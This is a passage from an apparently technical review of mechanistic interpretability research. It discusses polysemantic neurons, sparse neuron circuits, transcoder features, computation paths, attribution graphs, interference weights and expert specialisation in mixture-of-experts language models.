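Cammarata explains many of these extra triggers by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding to cases similar to those it already detects. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" extended to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The first and last cases would seem unrelated to someone who had not seen the middle one. Cammarata also found that inadequate tools sometimes make a neuron's uses look like exceptions. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated uses, but in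 many of them it was detecting that the word "boat" came next. A tool that examined only the preceding text could not show this.

This account makes polysemanticity less arbitrary, but the neuron's gate still takes just as long to describe. If "iy" and "do it yourself" lead to different continuations, a researcher still needs to know which case applies.

### Small circuits made of neurons

A task may depend on few neurons even if ordinary text prediction needs thousands. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They looked for a circuit, meaning a small set of units that produces this preference when every other unit is held at its average value.

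Their score m is the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb. For a circuit C in a model M, they define

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where ∅ means that all units are at their averages. If the gap is 5 in the full model, 1 with everything averaged and 4.8 with only the circuit running, faithfulness is 3.8/4, or 0.95. A second measure, completeness, applies the same formula after averaging out the circuit and keeping the rest, and should be close to zero.

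Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse than dictionary features, and Arora and colleagues attribute the gap to two choices. The first was to treat the entries of the layer's output vector as neurons. These entries are coordinates of the residual stream, and one real neuron affects thousands of them because it writes along a direction with many non-zero entries. Using the activations before the output matrix instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

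The second was the method for ranking units. Integrated gradients, the usual method, averages many gradient estimates and can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which freezes attention patterns, rescaling factors and the non-linear part of SiLU at their values for one input, so that a single backward pass gives every unit's score. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, and neurons were about as sparse as the features of a sparse autoencoder. The model has nearly 460,000 neurons, and the same neuron can be counted once at each position.

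The 200 neurons distinguish singular from plural, but the model needs others to produce a verb. Holding those others at their average preserves whatever they do in every test sentence, such as signalling that the text is English. The sentences also follow four simple templates, but Arora and colleagues found understandable neurons in a less uniform task too. When the model has to name the capital of the state that contains a given city, small sets of neurons represent the step from city to state, and changing them changes the answer.

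### Transcoder features that match neurons

If neurons are good units, a transcoder might learn features that match them. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for such matches in 13 published transcoders for dense Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its reading and writing directions both have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.7, with those of the same neuron half.

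Chance cannot explain matches this close. Vectors in Gemma 3 4B have 2,560 entries, and the best match for a random direction among the layer's 20,480 neuron halves would have a similarity of only about 0.09. But two vectors with a similarity of 0.7 can still differ, since the shared direction accounts for only about half of the feature's squared length.

The table shows how common these features are two thirds of the way through several models, at a slightly looser threshold of 0.6.

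| Model | Share of the dictionary | Share of feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 8.0% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.2% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (cross-layer) | 13.0% | 38.0% |

Neuron features make up a minority of each dictionary, but they fire more than ten times as often as other features on average, so they account for over half of the activations in most of these late layers. In Gemma 3 4B, they are nearly absent from the early layers and become common only about halfway through. In the 27B model, about 97,000 features match neurons, but the layer has only 43,000 neuron halves, so several features must often match the same half.

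A neuron feature is usually a more selective version of its neuron. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, such features fired about a third as often as their neurons, mostly when the neurons were strongly active. These features also matter to the model's performance. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. When Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the matching features' contributions, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 30.6%.

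The share of features that match neurons also depends on the transcoder's starting weights. With random starting weights, 11% of the features in one transcoder had a reading direction with a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron's. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized the reading directions to match the neurons', training preserved the alignment, and 92% of the features were above that threshold. This version reached the same loss faster. A low match rate is therefore weak evidence that a layer's computation lies outside its neurons, since a transcoder aligned with neurons can fit just as well.

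### What single neurons leave out

Neurons would be inadequate units if a layer computed many more features than it has neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, considers this unlikely. Linsefors expects models to pack extra features into the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater. Doing so among the neurons, Linsefors argues, would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. Linsefors also notes that VPD found fewer active components in dense layers than there are neurons, though this result comes from a small model.

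Common word pairs provide some evidence against treating single neurons as the sparse units. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 pairs such as "social security" and selected the single neuron and the single transcoder feature that best detected each one. In Gemma 3 4B, the text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the target pair in 75.6% of cases, while the text that most strongly activated the chosen neuron never did. Probes that used neurons still detected the pairs very accurately, so the neurons carried the information even though none specialised in it. On 113 broader classification tasks, single neurons matched or outperformed transcoder features.

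It is unclear whether such pairs function as units in the dense layer itself. A transcoder feature for "social security" might recover a combination that later layers use, or it might only help to reconstruct the output. The matching rate also depended on how the transcoder was trained, at 21.7% for one transcoder of Qwen 3 4B and 2.6% for another. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure to what extent the original model represents these features.

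A clearer case for learned features comes from a prompt that asks Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red". The model activates three polysemantic neurons in one layer and has no dedicated neuron for red. Transcoder features that combine two to four neurons do isolate the colour. When such a feature is active, the activations of a neuron it draws on form a cluster separate from that neuron's other uses. This supports using units slightly larger than a neuron, at least for some concepts.

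Another objection is that a neuron that looks simple on ordinary web text might do something else in situations unlike the training data. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problematic behaviour in such situations. Tigges and colleagues mention a neuron for Colorado with a rare "Tornado" mode, which a text sample that never mentioned tornadoes would miss. Rare modes have little effect on average loss, so the pruning tests would not reveal them either.

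### From sparse neurons to groups

Sparse activity alone does not show that neurons work in fixed teams. Whether they do also depends on the inputs, as the example with four ReLU neurons showed. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) proves that neurons specialise when a network learns from data made of K clusters, each with its own rule for the answer, so teams would be expected in this setting. In the simplest version, with two clusters, the first two coordinates of an input indicate its cluster. The answer depends on the third coordinate in cluster 1 and on the fourth in cluster 2. If training starts from small weights, each neuron learns to respond only to the directions that belong to one cluster. All the neurons that specialise in cluster 1 would then form a natural expert.

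Text does not divide neatly into separate categories, because a single word can be French, plural and part of a legal contract. Each of these properties may activate different neurons. Those neurons would be specialised and sparsely active without forming groups that switch on and off together.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama-3.1-8B for recurring groups of neurons. For each of about ten million prompts, they scored every neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the model's top prediction with respect to that activation, and kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. They then built a graph linking neurons that appeared together more often than expected from their individual frequencies, and divided it into communities. Unlike co-activation groups, these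 communities link neurons by their estimated effect on the prediction, and they can span many layers.

A community of neurons counts as explaining a prompt within a set of layers if it passes three tests. Removing the community must substantially change the prediction, removing all the neurons in those layers must also substantially change it, and keeping only the community must largely preserve it. In the last two tests, 17 neurons that matter on many prompts always stay on if they are in those layers.

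One community of six neurons across six layers makes the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Removing these neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99 from the original predictions. Keeping only these six and four always-on neurons, out of 86,016 in those layers, gave 0.053.

The six neurons largely duplicate one another. Removing any one of them had almost no effect, and the strongest neuron alone recovered most of the behaviour. Ablating the neurons one at a time would therefore give the false impression that none of them matters. But in a community that copies names from earlier text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

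Communities of up to 128 neurons explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Only 3.3% of prompts had a community that explained twelve or more layers. Shilov and colleagues stress that these figures are not upper limits, because the search examines only the last position of each prompt and may miss communities that are rare or share neurons. But most of the communities they found have narrow functions. Common phrases account for 42.3% of those they classified, while retrieval and computation account for 3.7%.

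These communities also don't look much like experts within a dense layer. The "an" community has one neuron in each of six layers, so grouping neurons within a single layer could not reveal it. Most other communities are also small, typically with fewer than ten neurons across two or three layers.

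## Defining computation paths and comparing them across inputs

A behaviour can depend on units in many layers, as the six "an" neurons show. To describe how a whole network handles an input, researchers join the active units of successive layers into a computation path. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router's choices already give a rough path. A dense network has no router, so researchers must decide which units belong on the path. They may include every neuron that is switched on, only the units needed to reproduce the output, or the units that contribute most to later ones. The same input can have very different paths under these definitions, and two inputs may share a path under one definition but not another.

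### Paths through open gates

The simplest case is a network of ReLU layers without constant terms, in which each layer reads only the layer before it. A ReLU neuron's output is its reading times a gate that is 1 or 0. A route from an input entry to the output passes through one neuron in each hidden layer, and the signal is multiplied by a weight at every step and by a gate at every neuron. Adding up all the routes gives the network's output exactly:

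y = Σₚ x(p) · A(x, p) · v(p)

Here x(p) is the input entry where path p starts, and v(p) is the product of the weights along the path. A(x, p) is the product of the gates, which is 1 if every neuron on the path is on and 0 otherwise. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, use this formula to separate the terms that depend on the input from those that do not. The weights are the same for every input, so A(x, p) fully specifies which part of the network is running.

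Two inputs share a hidden path if both switch on every neuron along it. To construct such a path, we pick one neuron in each layer from those that are active on both inputs. Any pick in one layer can be combined with any pick in the next, so the number of shared paths is a product:

shared paths = s₁ · s₂ · … · s_L

where sₗ is the number of neurons in layer l that are active on both inputs. To compare two inputs x and x′, Lakshminarayanan and Singh multiply x(p) A(x, p) by x′(p) A(x′, p) and add up the results over all paths. In a fully connected network, every input entry leads into every hidden path, so the sum equals the dot product x · x′ times the number of shared paths. They call this quantity the neural path kernel. Lakshminarayanan, Singh and Rajkumar (2022), in *Explicitising the Implicit Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks via Duality*, state the product form as a theorem.

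The following example has three hidden layers.

| Neurons active on | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Total neurons | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 3 · 2 · 3 = 18 |
| Input 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 2 · 2 · 3 = 12 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 · 1 · 2 = 4 |
| At least one | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 18 + 12 − 4 = 26 |

The usual measure of overlap, the Jaccard index, divides the number of items two sets share by the number that appear in at least one of them. For neurons it is 5/10, or 0.5, but for paths it is 4/26, or about 0.15. The gap grows with depth. If two inputs share 90% of their active neurons in each of 32 layers, they share 0.9³², or about 3%, of their paths. A single layer with no shared neurons reduces the path overlap to zero.

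Transformers are less extreme, because each layer adds to the residual stream and a path can skip any layer. Lakshminarayanan, Singh and Rajkumar show that skip connections turn the kernel into a sum over all the ways of including or skipping the blocks. If every layer in the example can be skipped, each layer gives a path one extra option. The inputs then have 4 · 3 · 4 = 48 and 3 · 3 · 4 = 36 paths and share 3 · 2 · 3 = 18, which gives an overlap of 18/66, or 0.27.

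The pattern of open gates evidently contains much of what a network learns. Lakshminarayanan and Singh froze the gates of a trained image classifier and trained a new set of weights from scratch. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, the new network was 79.7% accurate, compared with 80.3% for an ordinary network. With gates from an untrained network, accuracy was 67.1%.

In a later experiment, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues applied each layer's gates at a different layer and again trained new weights. This rearrangement leaves the kernel the same, because a product does not depend on the order of its factors. A larger network, VGG-16, reached 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with its gates rearranged, against 93.6% for the original. The rearranged networks are very unlikely to go through the same intermediate steps as the original, so knowing which paths are open is not enough to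 identify the mechanism.

Defining paths by their gates also treats a path whose weights multiply to nearly zero the same as one that determines the output. This definition requires neurons that switch off completely, unlike GELU and SwiGLU neurons.

### Paths selected to preserve the output

A more selective definition keeps only the units needed to reproduce the network's answer. Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, worked with a version of VGG-16 that sorts photos into 1,000 classes. They multiplied the output of each channel (a set of neurons that apply the same filter across the image) by a control gate λ, which cannot be negative. For each image, they adjusted all the gates to minimise

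L(f(x), f(x; Λ)) + γ Σ |λ|

where L measures how far the gated network's predictions are from the original ones, Λ is the full set of gates, and γ sets the pressure to close them. They started with every gate at 1, took 30 steps of gradient descent, and kept the best gates that left the network's top answer unchanged.

The resulting paths contained 13.5% of the channels on average. Removing the least active channels until the answer changed left 88.8% of channels. Because the paths are chosen to preserve the top answer, switching off their channels in the full network is a better test of whether those channels matter. Switching off the 1% of each path's channels with the largest gates, about 0.13% of all channels, lowered accuracy by 34 points. Images of the same class also tended to have similar gates. *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) goes further and describes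 the critical paths of different classes as almost exclusive.

A small set of units that reproduces the output may not be the set that produced it. Suppose a network has two neurons, a and b = ReLU(1 − a), and outputs a + b. On an input with a = 1, neuron b is off and the output is 1. If we remove a by setting it to 0, neuron b switches on and the output is still 1. A search for the smallest path that reproduces the output could therefore return b, even though b contributed nothing to the original output.

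Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, found that pruning real networks can select paths containing neurons that were off on the original image. They designed a pruning algorithm to seek out such paths in VGG-16 and had it keep 10% of the neurons. About 69% of the neurons it kept had been off, compared with about 8% for the method of Wang and colleagues. The latter result depended on starting the gates at 1. Random starting values led to paths further from the original activity, so the objective itself does not rule out these false paths.

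Khakzar and colleagues instead rank neurons by their contribution, for example by multiplying each activation by the gradient of the output. A neuron that is off gets a score of zero. When they analyse the selected path, they hold all other neurons at their original values, so no new neurons switch on. This avoids the false paths, but the path describes how the output responds to small changes while the rest of the network stays fixed, and it may not work as a network on its own.

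### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues also define paths by contribution, but they use transcoder features and measure the effect of each feature on later ones. The result is what they call an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible next tokens and error terms for what the transcoders fail to reproduce. An edge's strength is the source's activation times its virtual weight to the target, as in the analysis by Dunefsky and colleagues. Because Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values for the prompt, the virtual weight can include all the direct routes from source to target, through attention heads as well as along the residual stream.

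With these quantities fixed, a feature's incoming edges add up to its value before the activation threshold is applied. Suppose two features with activations of 4 and 2 connect to a third with weights of 0.5 and −0.25, and an error node adds 0.3. The edges are 2, −0.5 and 0.3, which add up to 1.8. If the third feature's threshold is 1, it is active, but it would be inactive without the first feature.

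Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it, keeping the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or indirectly. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and lowers the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers simplify it further by grouping similar features by hand.

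One of Ameisen and colleagues' examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model continues with "DAG". The graph has three main chains, starting from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each runs through features that promote the word's first letter in the right position in the acronym, and then to a feature that promotes "DAG". "National" has little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which is held fixed in the graph.

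*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source tool that builds these graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters. Hanna and colleagues warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of its influence comes from error nodes, which cannot be traced further back because they have no inputs. Cross-layer features may also skip steps that the original model takes. Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs by changing features in the original model and observing the effects on other features and on the output. The effects generally agreed qualitatively with the graphs, with some deviations.

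### How much overlap to expect by chance

The simplest way to compare two inputs' paths is to count the units they share, but the count means little without a baseline. Suppose each input activates 200 of 10,000 units, which is close to VPD's 205 of about 10,000 components. If the two sets were random, each unit in the first would have a 2% chance of being in the second, so they would share about 4 units, and rarely more than 8. Their Jaccard index would be about 4/396, or 1%.

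Real units are not equally active, and this raises the baseline. If unit i is active on a share pᵢ of inputs, two unrelated inputs share on average

Σᵢ pᵢ²

units. With all pᵢ at 0.02, this gives 10,000 · 0.0004 = 4. Now suppose that 100 units are always on, and the other 9,900 supply the remaining 100 active units at random. Each input still activates 200, but two unrelated inputs now share about 101, and the Jaccard index rises to 34%. For a given average number of active units, the expected overlap is smallest when all units are equally active.

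Always-on units are common, including the shared experts in converted models and VPD's attention components. Even a few of them can make unrelated inputs appear to use the same path, so a fair baseline should keep each unit's firing rate, for example by shuffling the inputs on which it fires.

### Weighted overlap and causal interchange

Counting active units also treats weak and strong ones alike. Suppose four units have strengths of 10, 1, 1 and 0 on one input and 10, 0, 0 and 1 on another. Only one of the four is active on both inputs, so the Jaccard index is 0.25. A weighted version divides the sum of the smaller strengths in each pair by the sum of the larger ones. This gives 10/13, or about 0.77, because the only strong unit has the same strength on both inputs. The control gates of Wang and colleagues allow this kind of comparison because they give each channel a weight instead of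 only marking it as on or off.

Weighting units makes the result depend less on the threshold for "active", but one still has to choose the weights. A unit can be strongly active while another cancels its effect, so ranking units by activation may give a different order from ranking them by contribution.

Neither measure accounts for interchangeable paths. If either of two neurons is enough to produce an answer, one input's selected path may contain the first neuron and another's the second. The overlap is zero, although the paths serve the same function. Researchers can test for this causally by running each input on the other's path and replacing the activity outside the path with values that contain no information about the answer. If the answers don't change, the paths are interchangeable for that task.

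The earlier network for |z| fails this test. On z = 2, the path is the neuron that computes ReLU(z). On that path, z = −2 gives 0 instead of 2, so the two inputs need different neurons. The test should run in both directions, because a large path may work for both inputs when the smaller path works for only one. The result is also uninformative without the path sizes, since the whole network always passes.

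### What studies of overlap have found

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits across six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They used 1,000 examples per task and defined each example's circuit as the 10% of units with the highest estimated importance. A task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of its examples' circuits. They analyzed two kinds of units separately, first attention heads and whole dense layers, then single neurons. The table shows results with importance estimated by integrated gradients, except for the last row, which compares this method with RelP.

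| Measure | Heads and whole dense layers | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that is in the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Overlap between two tasks' circuits (Jaccard) | 0.56 | Near 0 for most pairs |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Overlap between the two methods' circuits for the same task (Jaccard) | 0.23 | 0.16 |

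When the units are large, examples of the same task share most of a circuit, but so do examples of different tasks. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were dense layers. A whole dense layer is on nearly every path, so overlap at this level cannot show whether the layer contains experts. Merullo and colleagues (2024), whom Li and Subramani cite, found that two tasks shared 78% of their attention heads in GPT-2 Medium and took this as a sign of a shared algorithm. The Llama results suggest that some shared components are simply needed for every task.

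Single neurons distinguish tasks much better, but few recur from one example to the next. If each example's neurons were a random 10%, almost none would appear in half of the examples, so the observed 3.9% is more than equal firing rates would produce. It is still far from a fixed set of neurons for each task. The 200-neuron circuit that Arora and colleagues found for verb agreement came from sentences with nearly identical structure, which may be why it was so stable. In Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoder features were about as task-specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent across examples.

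With large units, the circuits that two methods find for the same task overlap less than the circuits that one method finds for two different tasks (last row of the table). Low overlap between circuits from different studies is therefore very weak evidence that the models work differently.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a causal test to check whether such differences matter. The models had to copy a word from earlier in a meaningless sequence. Each model saw five words, then a target word, then ten distractors, then the same five words again, and had to predict the target. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They extracted circuits three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, 75 in total. Here a circuit is a set of connections between attention heads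 and dense layers. The extraction method removes a connection if replacing its signal with one from a corrupted prompt barely changes the output.

The circuits for different word-frequency bands had different connections, and those for rare words were systematically larger. But when Makou and colleagues ran inputs from one band on another band's circuit, connections unique to one band's circuit helped on the other bands too. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also gave no evidence that the model computed them differently. Set overlap alone would suggest specialised paths for rare and common words that these tests did not find. Makou and colleagues call this pattern "phantom specialization".

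Repeated extractions from the same band also differed. When several connections can do the same job, the method keeps only some of them, and small differences in the data can change which ones. A similar process could partly explain why few neurons recurred in Li and Subramani's results, though they did not run one example on another example's circuit.

This negative result is informative only if the test can detect real differences, so Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy a word after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Direct ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the test detected the difference. On the copying task, the smallest accuracy difference the test could reliably detect was about 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. They did not examine features or neurons inside a dense layer, so rare and common words may still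 use different experts there.

They also found that keeping all the outgoing connections of every component in a circuit, including those the method rejected, raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Many studies evaluate circuits this way, but with so many extra connections, almost any two circuits would look interchangeable.

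### Why local graphs do not add up to a wiring diagram

An attribution graph describes one prompt. A single diagram of all the connections, from which one could read the path for any input, would be more useful, but merging many graphs does not produce one. Each graph has its own attention patterns, rescaling factors and error nodes, so the edges between the same two features can differ across prompts. Each graph also omits inactive features, including those that other features suppressed, and is pruned for one output.

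Virtual weights along the residual stream don't depend on the prompt, but many of them are misleading because overlapping directions interfere with each other. The same interference made the connections through MOLT maps hard to read. Researchers call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found many virtual weights between features that were never active together in millions of tokens.

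Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured interference in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its dense layer with a transcoder and wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and predictions. This gave about 331 million weights, over a hundred times as many as in the original model. They then scored the weights in two ways.

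**Effectiveness** estimates how much the model's predictions would change without the weight:

effectiveness = ½ · average over inputs of Varₚ(a)

Here a is the list of amounts the weight adds to the scores of the possible next tokens, and Varₚ is the variance of a under the model's predicted probabilities p. If a weight changes only token i's score, the variance is aᵢ² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). A weight that adds 3 to the score of a token with probability 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.00045 on that input. A weight that adds only 1 to the score of a token with probability 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105, more than 200 times as much. Large weights can therefore be ineffective if they promote tokens that the rest of the model makes very unlikely.

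A weight's **helpfulness** is the average rise in prediction loss when that weight is removed. A harmful weight has negative helpfulness because removing it lowers the loss.

The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". The last token before the answer is "IN", whose largest virtual weight promotes "utions". That continuation never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". The top continuations by effectiveness are "T" and "E", which both make sense. This example is strong evidence that interference is real, because the connection runs directly from a token to a prediction and so cannot be caused by a poorly trained transcoder.

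Looking at a single path can be misleading, even when its weights are large. For example, one transcoder feature responds to line breaks in code, but its largest positive input weights come from positions in the text. These weights have little net effect because positions also reach the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. The weights that matter are mostly negative and stop the feature from responding to other kinds of blank space. For some other features, the largest weights are also the ones that matter.

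Nearly all of the model's most effective weights are helpful. In each family of connections, the most effective helpful weights are at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Moderately effective weights are a mix of helpful and harmful, and many weights do almost nothing. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raises the loss by about 0.01, and removing the least effective 85% raises it by 0.07.

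That still leaves about 50 million weights for a one-layer model. Turner and colleagues doubt that a better score would help much, since nearly half of a random sample of weights had positive average helpfulness. A less strict goal looks more achievable, because the top 2.4% of weights account for an estimated 90% of total helpfulness. But that is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times as many as the original model has, and the estimate ignores how the effects of several removals combine. Turner and colleagues suspect that different units, such as parts of speech instead of individual tokens, might give a sparser diagram. The model is tiny and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so these percentages may not apply to large models.

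### Training features to have few connections

Sparsely connected cross-layer transcoders are designed to prevent interference during training rather than filter it out afterwards. Each pair of features has a switch that opens or closes the virtual weight between them. Training sets the switches, with a penalty for open ones, and the settings are the same for every input. Each feature gets its input from the few earlier features it is connected to instead of from the original residual stream. In principle, this produces one diagram for all prompts.

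An early trial on the six-layer model Pythia-70M gave mixed results. In a version with a median of about 100 connections per feature, many features and connections were understandable. The error fell as the number of connections grew, but it stayed above that of ordinary dictionaries even with every connection open, because each layer received the errors of earlier ones. Many features also stopped firing during training, with or without the switches.

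Feature splitting makes sparse connections harder to achieve. A later feature that responds to animals might need separate connections to features for elephants, lizards, cats and hundreds of others, instead of one connection to a single "animal" feature. The amount of computation is another obstacle, because with a million features per layer, each pair of layers has 10¹² possible connections. The method also takes its attention patterns from the original model, so the diagram still depends on the prompt wherever information moves between positions.

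## Networks trained with routing or sparse weights

A transcoder with few connections only approximates a network that was trained without that constraint. Researchers can also build sparsity into a network from the start, so they don't have to infer which parts are active. These networks show what real experts look like, and therefore what to expect of any experts hidden in dense layers.

### How far single experts specialise

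Neurons inside experts seem to be cleaner (more specific to one concept) than neurons in dense layers. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared six mixture-of-experts models with six dense ones on 58 concepts, such as adjectives, LaTeX fractions and loops in code. For each concept, they picked the k neurons whose average activation differed most between tokens with and without it, and trained a simple classifier on those neurons alone. In the mixture-of-experts models, one neuron was often nearly enough to detect the concept. Dense models did much worse with one neuron. The gap narrowed as k grew, and was widest for mixture-of-experts models that run a small share of their experts. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, also found that neurons get cleaner as the share of active experts falls.

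The comparison is biased towards experts, though. Each expert's classifier was given only the tokens routed to that expert, and inneratom-ai's k-means check showed that sorting tokens is enough to make neurons look selective. Herbst and colleagues also balanced their examples before this filtering, so the examples left for each expert could be unbalanced. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are adjectives, a classifier that always predicts "adjective" gets an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.95. They also report the score of the best layer or expert in the whole model, and sparser models have more experts to choose from. The token counts below assume even routing.

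| Model | Experts active | Candidates for the best score | Tokens per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | – | 32 | 5,000 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 256 | about 1,250 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 1,024 | about 625 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6,144 | about 310 |

Only a quarter of these tokens were used for testing. The best of 6,144 scores, each based on about 80 tokens, would be high even if the typical expert were no cleaner than a dense layer.

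Herbst and colleagues then treated whole experts as the units of analysis. A language model described hundreds of experts, using the passages in which each one added most to the residual stream. A second model used the descriptions to distinguish each expert's passages from those of other experts, and most descriptions scored above 0.8. These results suggest that experts perform narrow tasks. For example, one closes brackets in LaTeX, and another completes chemical terms with endings such as "-amine".

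These descriptions cover only each expert's top 40 passages, whereas an average OLMoE expert processed about 250,000 of the two million tokens searched. In a further test on new sentences written to fit the descriptions, the experts usually ranked among the main contributors on their own sentences, which supports the descriptions. They were absent on 80% of the sentences written for other experts, but this is little evidence for the descriptions, because OLMoE skips 56 of its 64 experts on every token, so an expert chosen at random would be absent 87.5% of the time.

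Experts in general have some theme, but each also serves many unrelated purposes. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) found the 20 dictionary features that best predict the selection of each expert and sorted the features' descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If the 32 experts in a layer of gpt-oss-20b divided these clusters neatly, each would have one or two. In a late layer, an expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters on average, compared with about 16.6 for random features. The figure for OLMoE was similar, at 10.8. Explanations that combine several features scored 0.49 at predicting routing in gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.30 for explanations based on which tokens an expert receives.

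Lasy and colleagues suggest that experts mix subjects for the same reason neurons do. Unrelated subjects rarely occur together, so one expert can handle both with little interference. A second reason is that training usually rewards the router for using all experts equally, so if a small batch of text covers few subjects, the router has to spread each subject over many experts. This seems less likely to apply to OLMoE, which trained on batches of four million tokens.

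### What the router responds to

Routing does depend on meaning, but only slightly. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, compared sentences that use a word in the same sense or in different senses, as in "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". If two inputs share o experts, with k of N active on each, their overlap score is

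(o − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

where k²/N is the number that two random selections would share. DeepSeek-R1 runs 8 of 256 routed experts, so chance gives 0.25 shared experts, and sharing five gives a score of 4.75/7.75, or 0.61. In all six models tested, the score was higher when the sense was the same. The difference was statistically clear but amounted to only a few hundredths, and it was generally largest in the middle layers.

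This is partly because routers are simple. A router scores the experts by multiplying a token's vector by a matrix P, so the scores of two tokens with vectors h₁ and h₂ differ by P(h₁ − h₂). *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) points out that tokens with similar vectors must therefore get similar sets of experts, whatever those experts contain. Tokens with different vectors can also get the same experts, if P maps their difference to zero. Specialisation therefore largely reflects how earlier layers have arranged the token vectors.

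The reward for equal use trains the router to ignore what tokens have in common. Suppose every token's vector is μ + ξ, where μ is common to all tokens and ξ is specific to one. The router can balance its experts by making Pμ the same for every expert, because adding a constant to all the scores changes neither their ranking nor the gates. Even so, in the deeper layers of some models, prompts on unrelated subjects activated nearly the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick conclude that understanding experts is at least as hard as understanding the vectors they receive.

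Some experts hardly specialise by subject at all. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested three models and found that a small group of experts received most of the routing weight in every subject, even in models with built-in shared experts. The always-on units often reported in dense layers may therefore be a normal feature of sparse networks rather than a fault of the decomposition methods.

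### Routes through several layers

A route through several experts can be specialized even when each expert serves several purposes. For example, if one expert handles colours and dates, and an expert in the next layer handles dates and verbs, only dates pass through both.

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, traced each token's route through the layers by following its highest-ranked expert. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, colons took visibly different routes through the 48 layers depending on whether they marked a type in Python code, introduced something or separated hours from minutes. In gpt-oss-20b, tokens that shared an expert in every layer from 8 to 16 formed coherent groups, such as brand names in English and Chinese. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) similarly reports routes for punctuation, people's names and verbs of speech.

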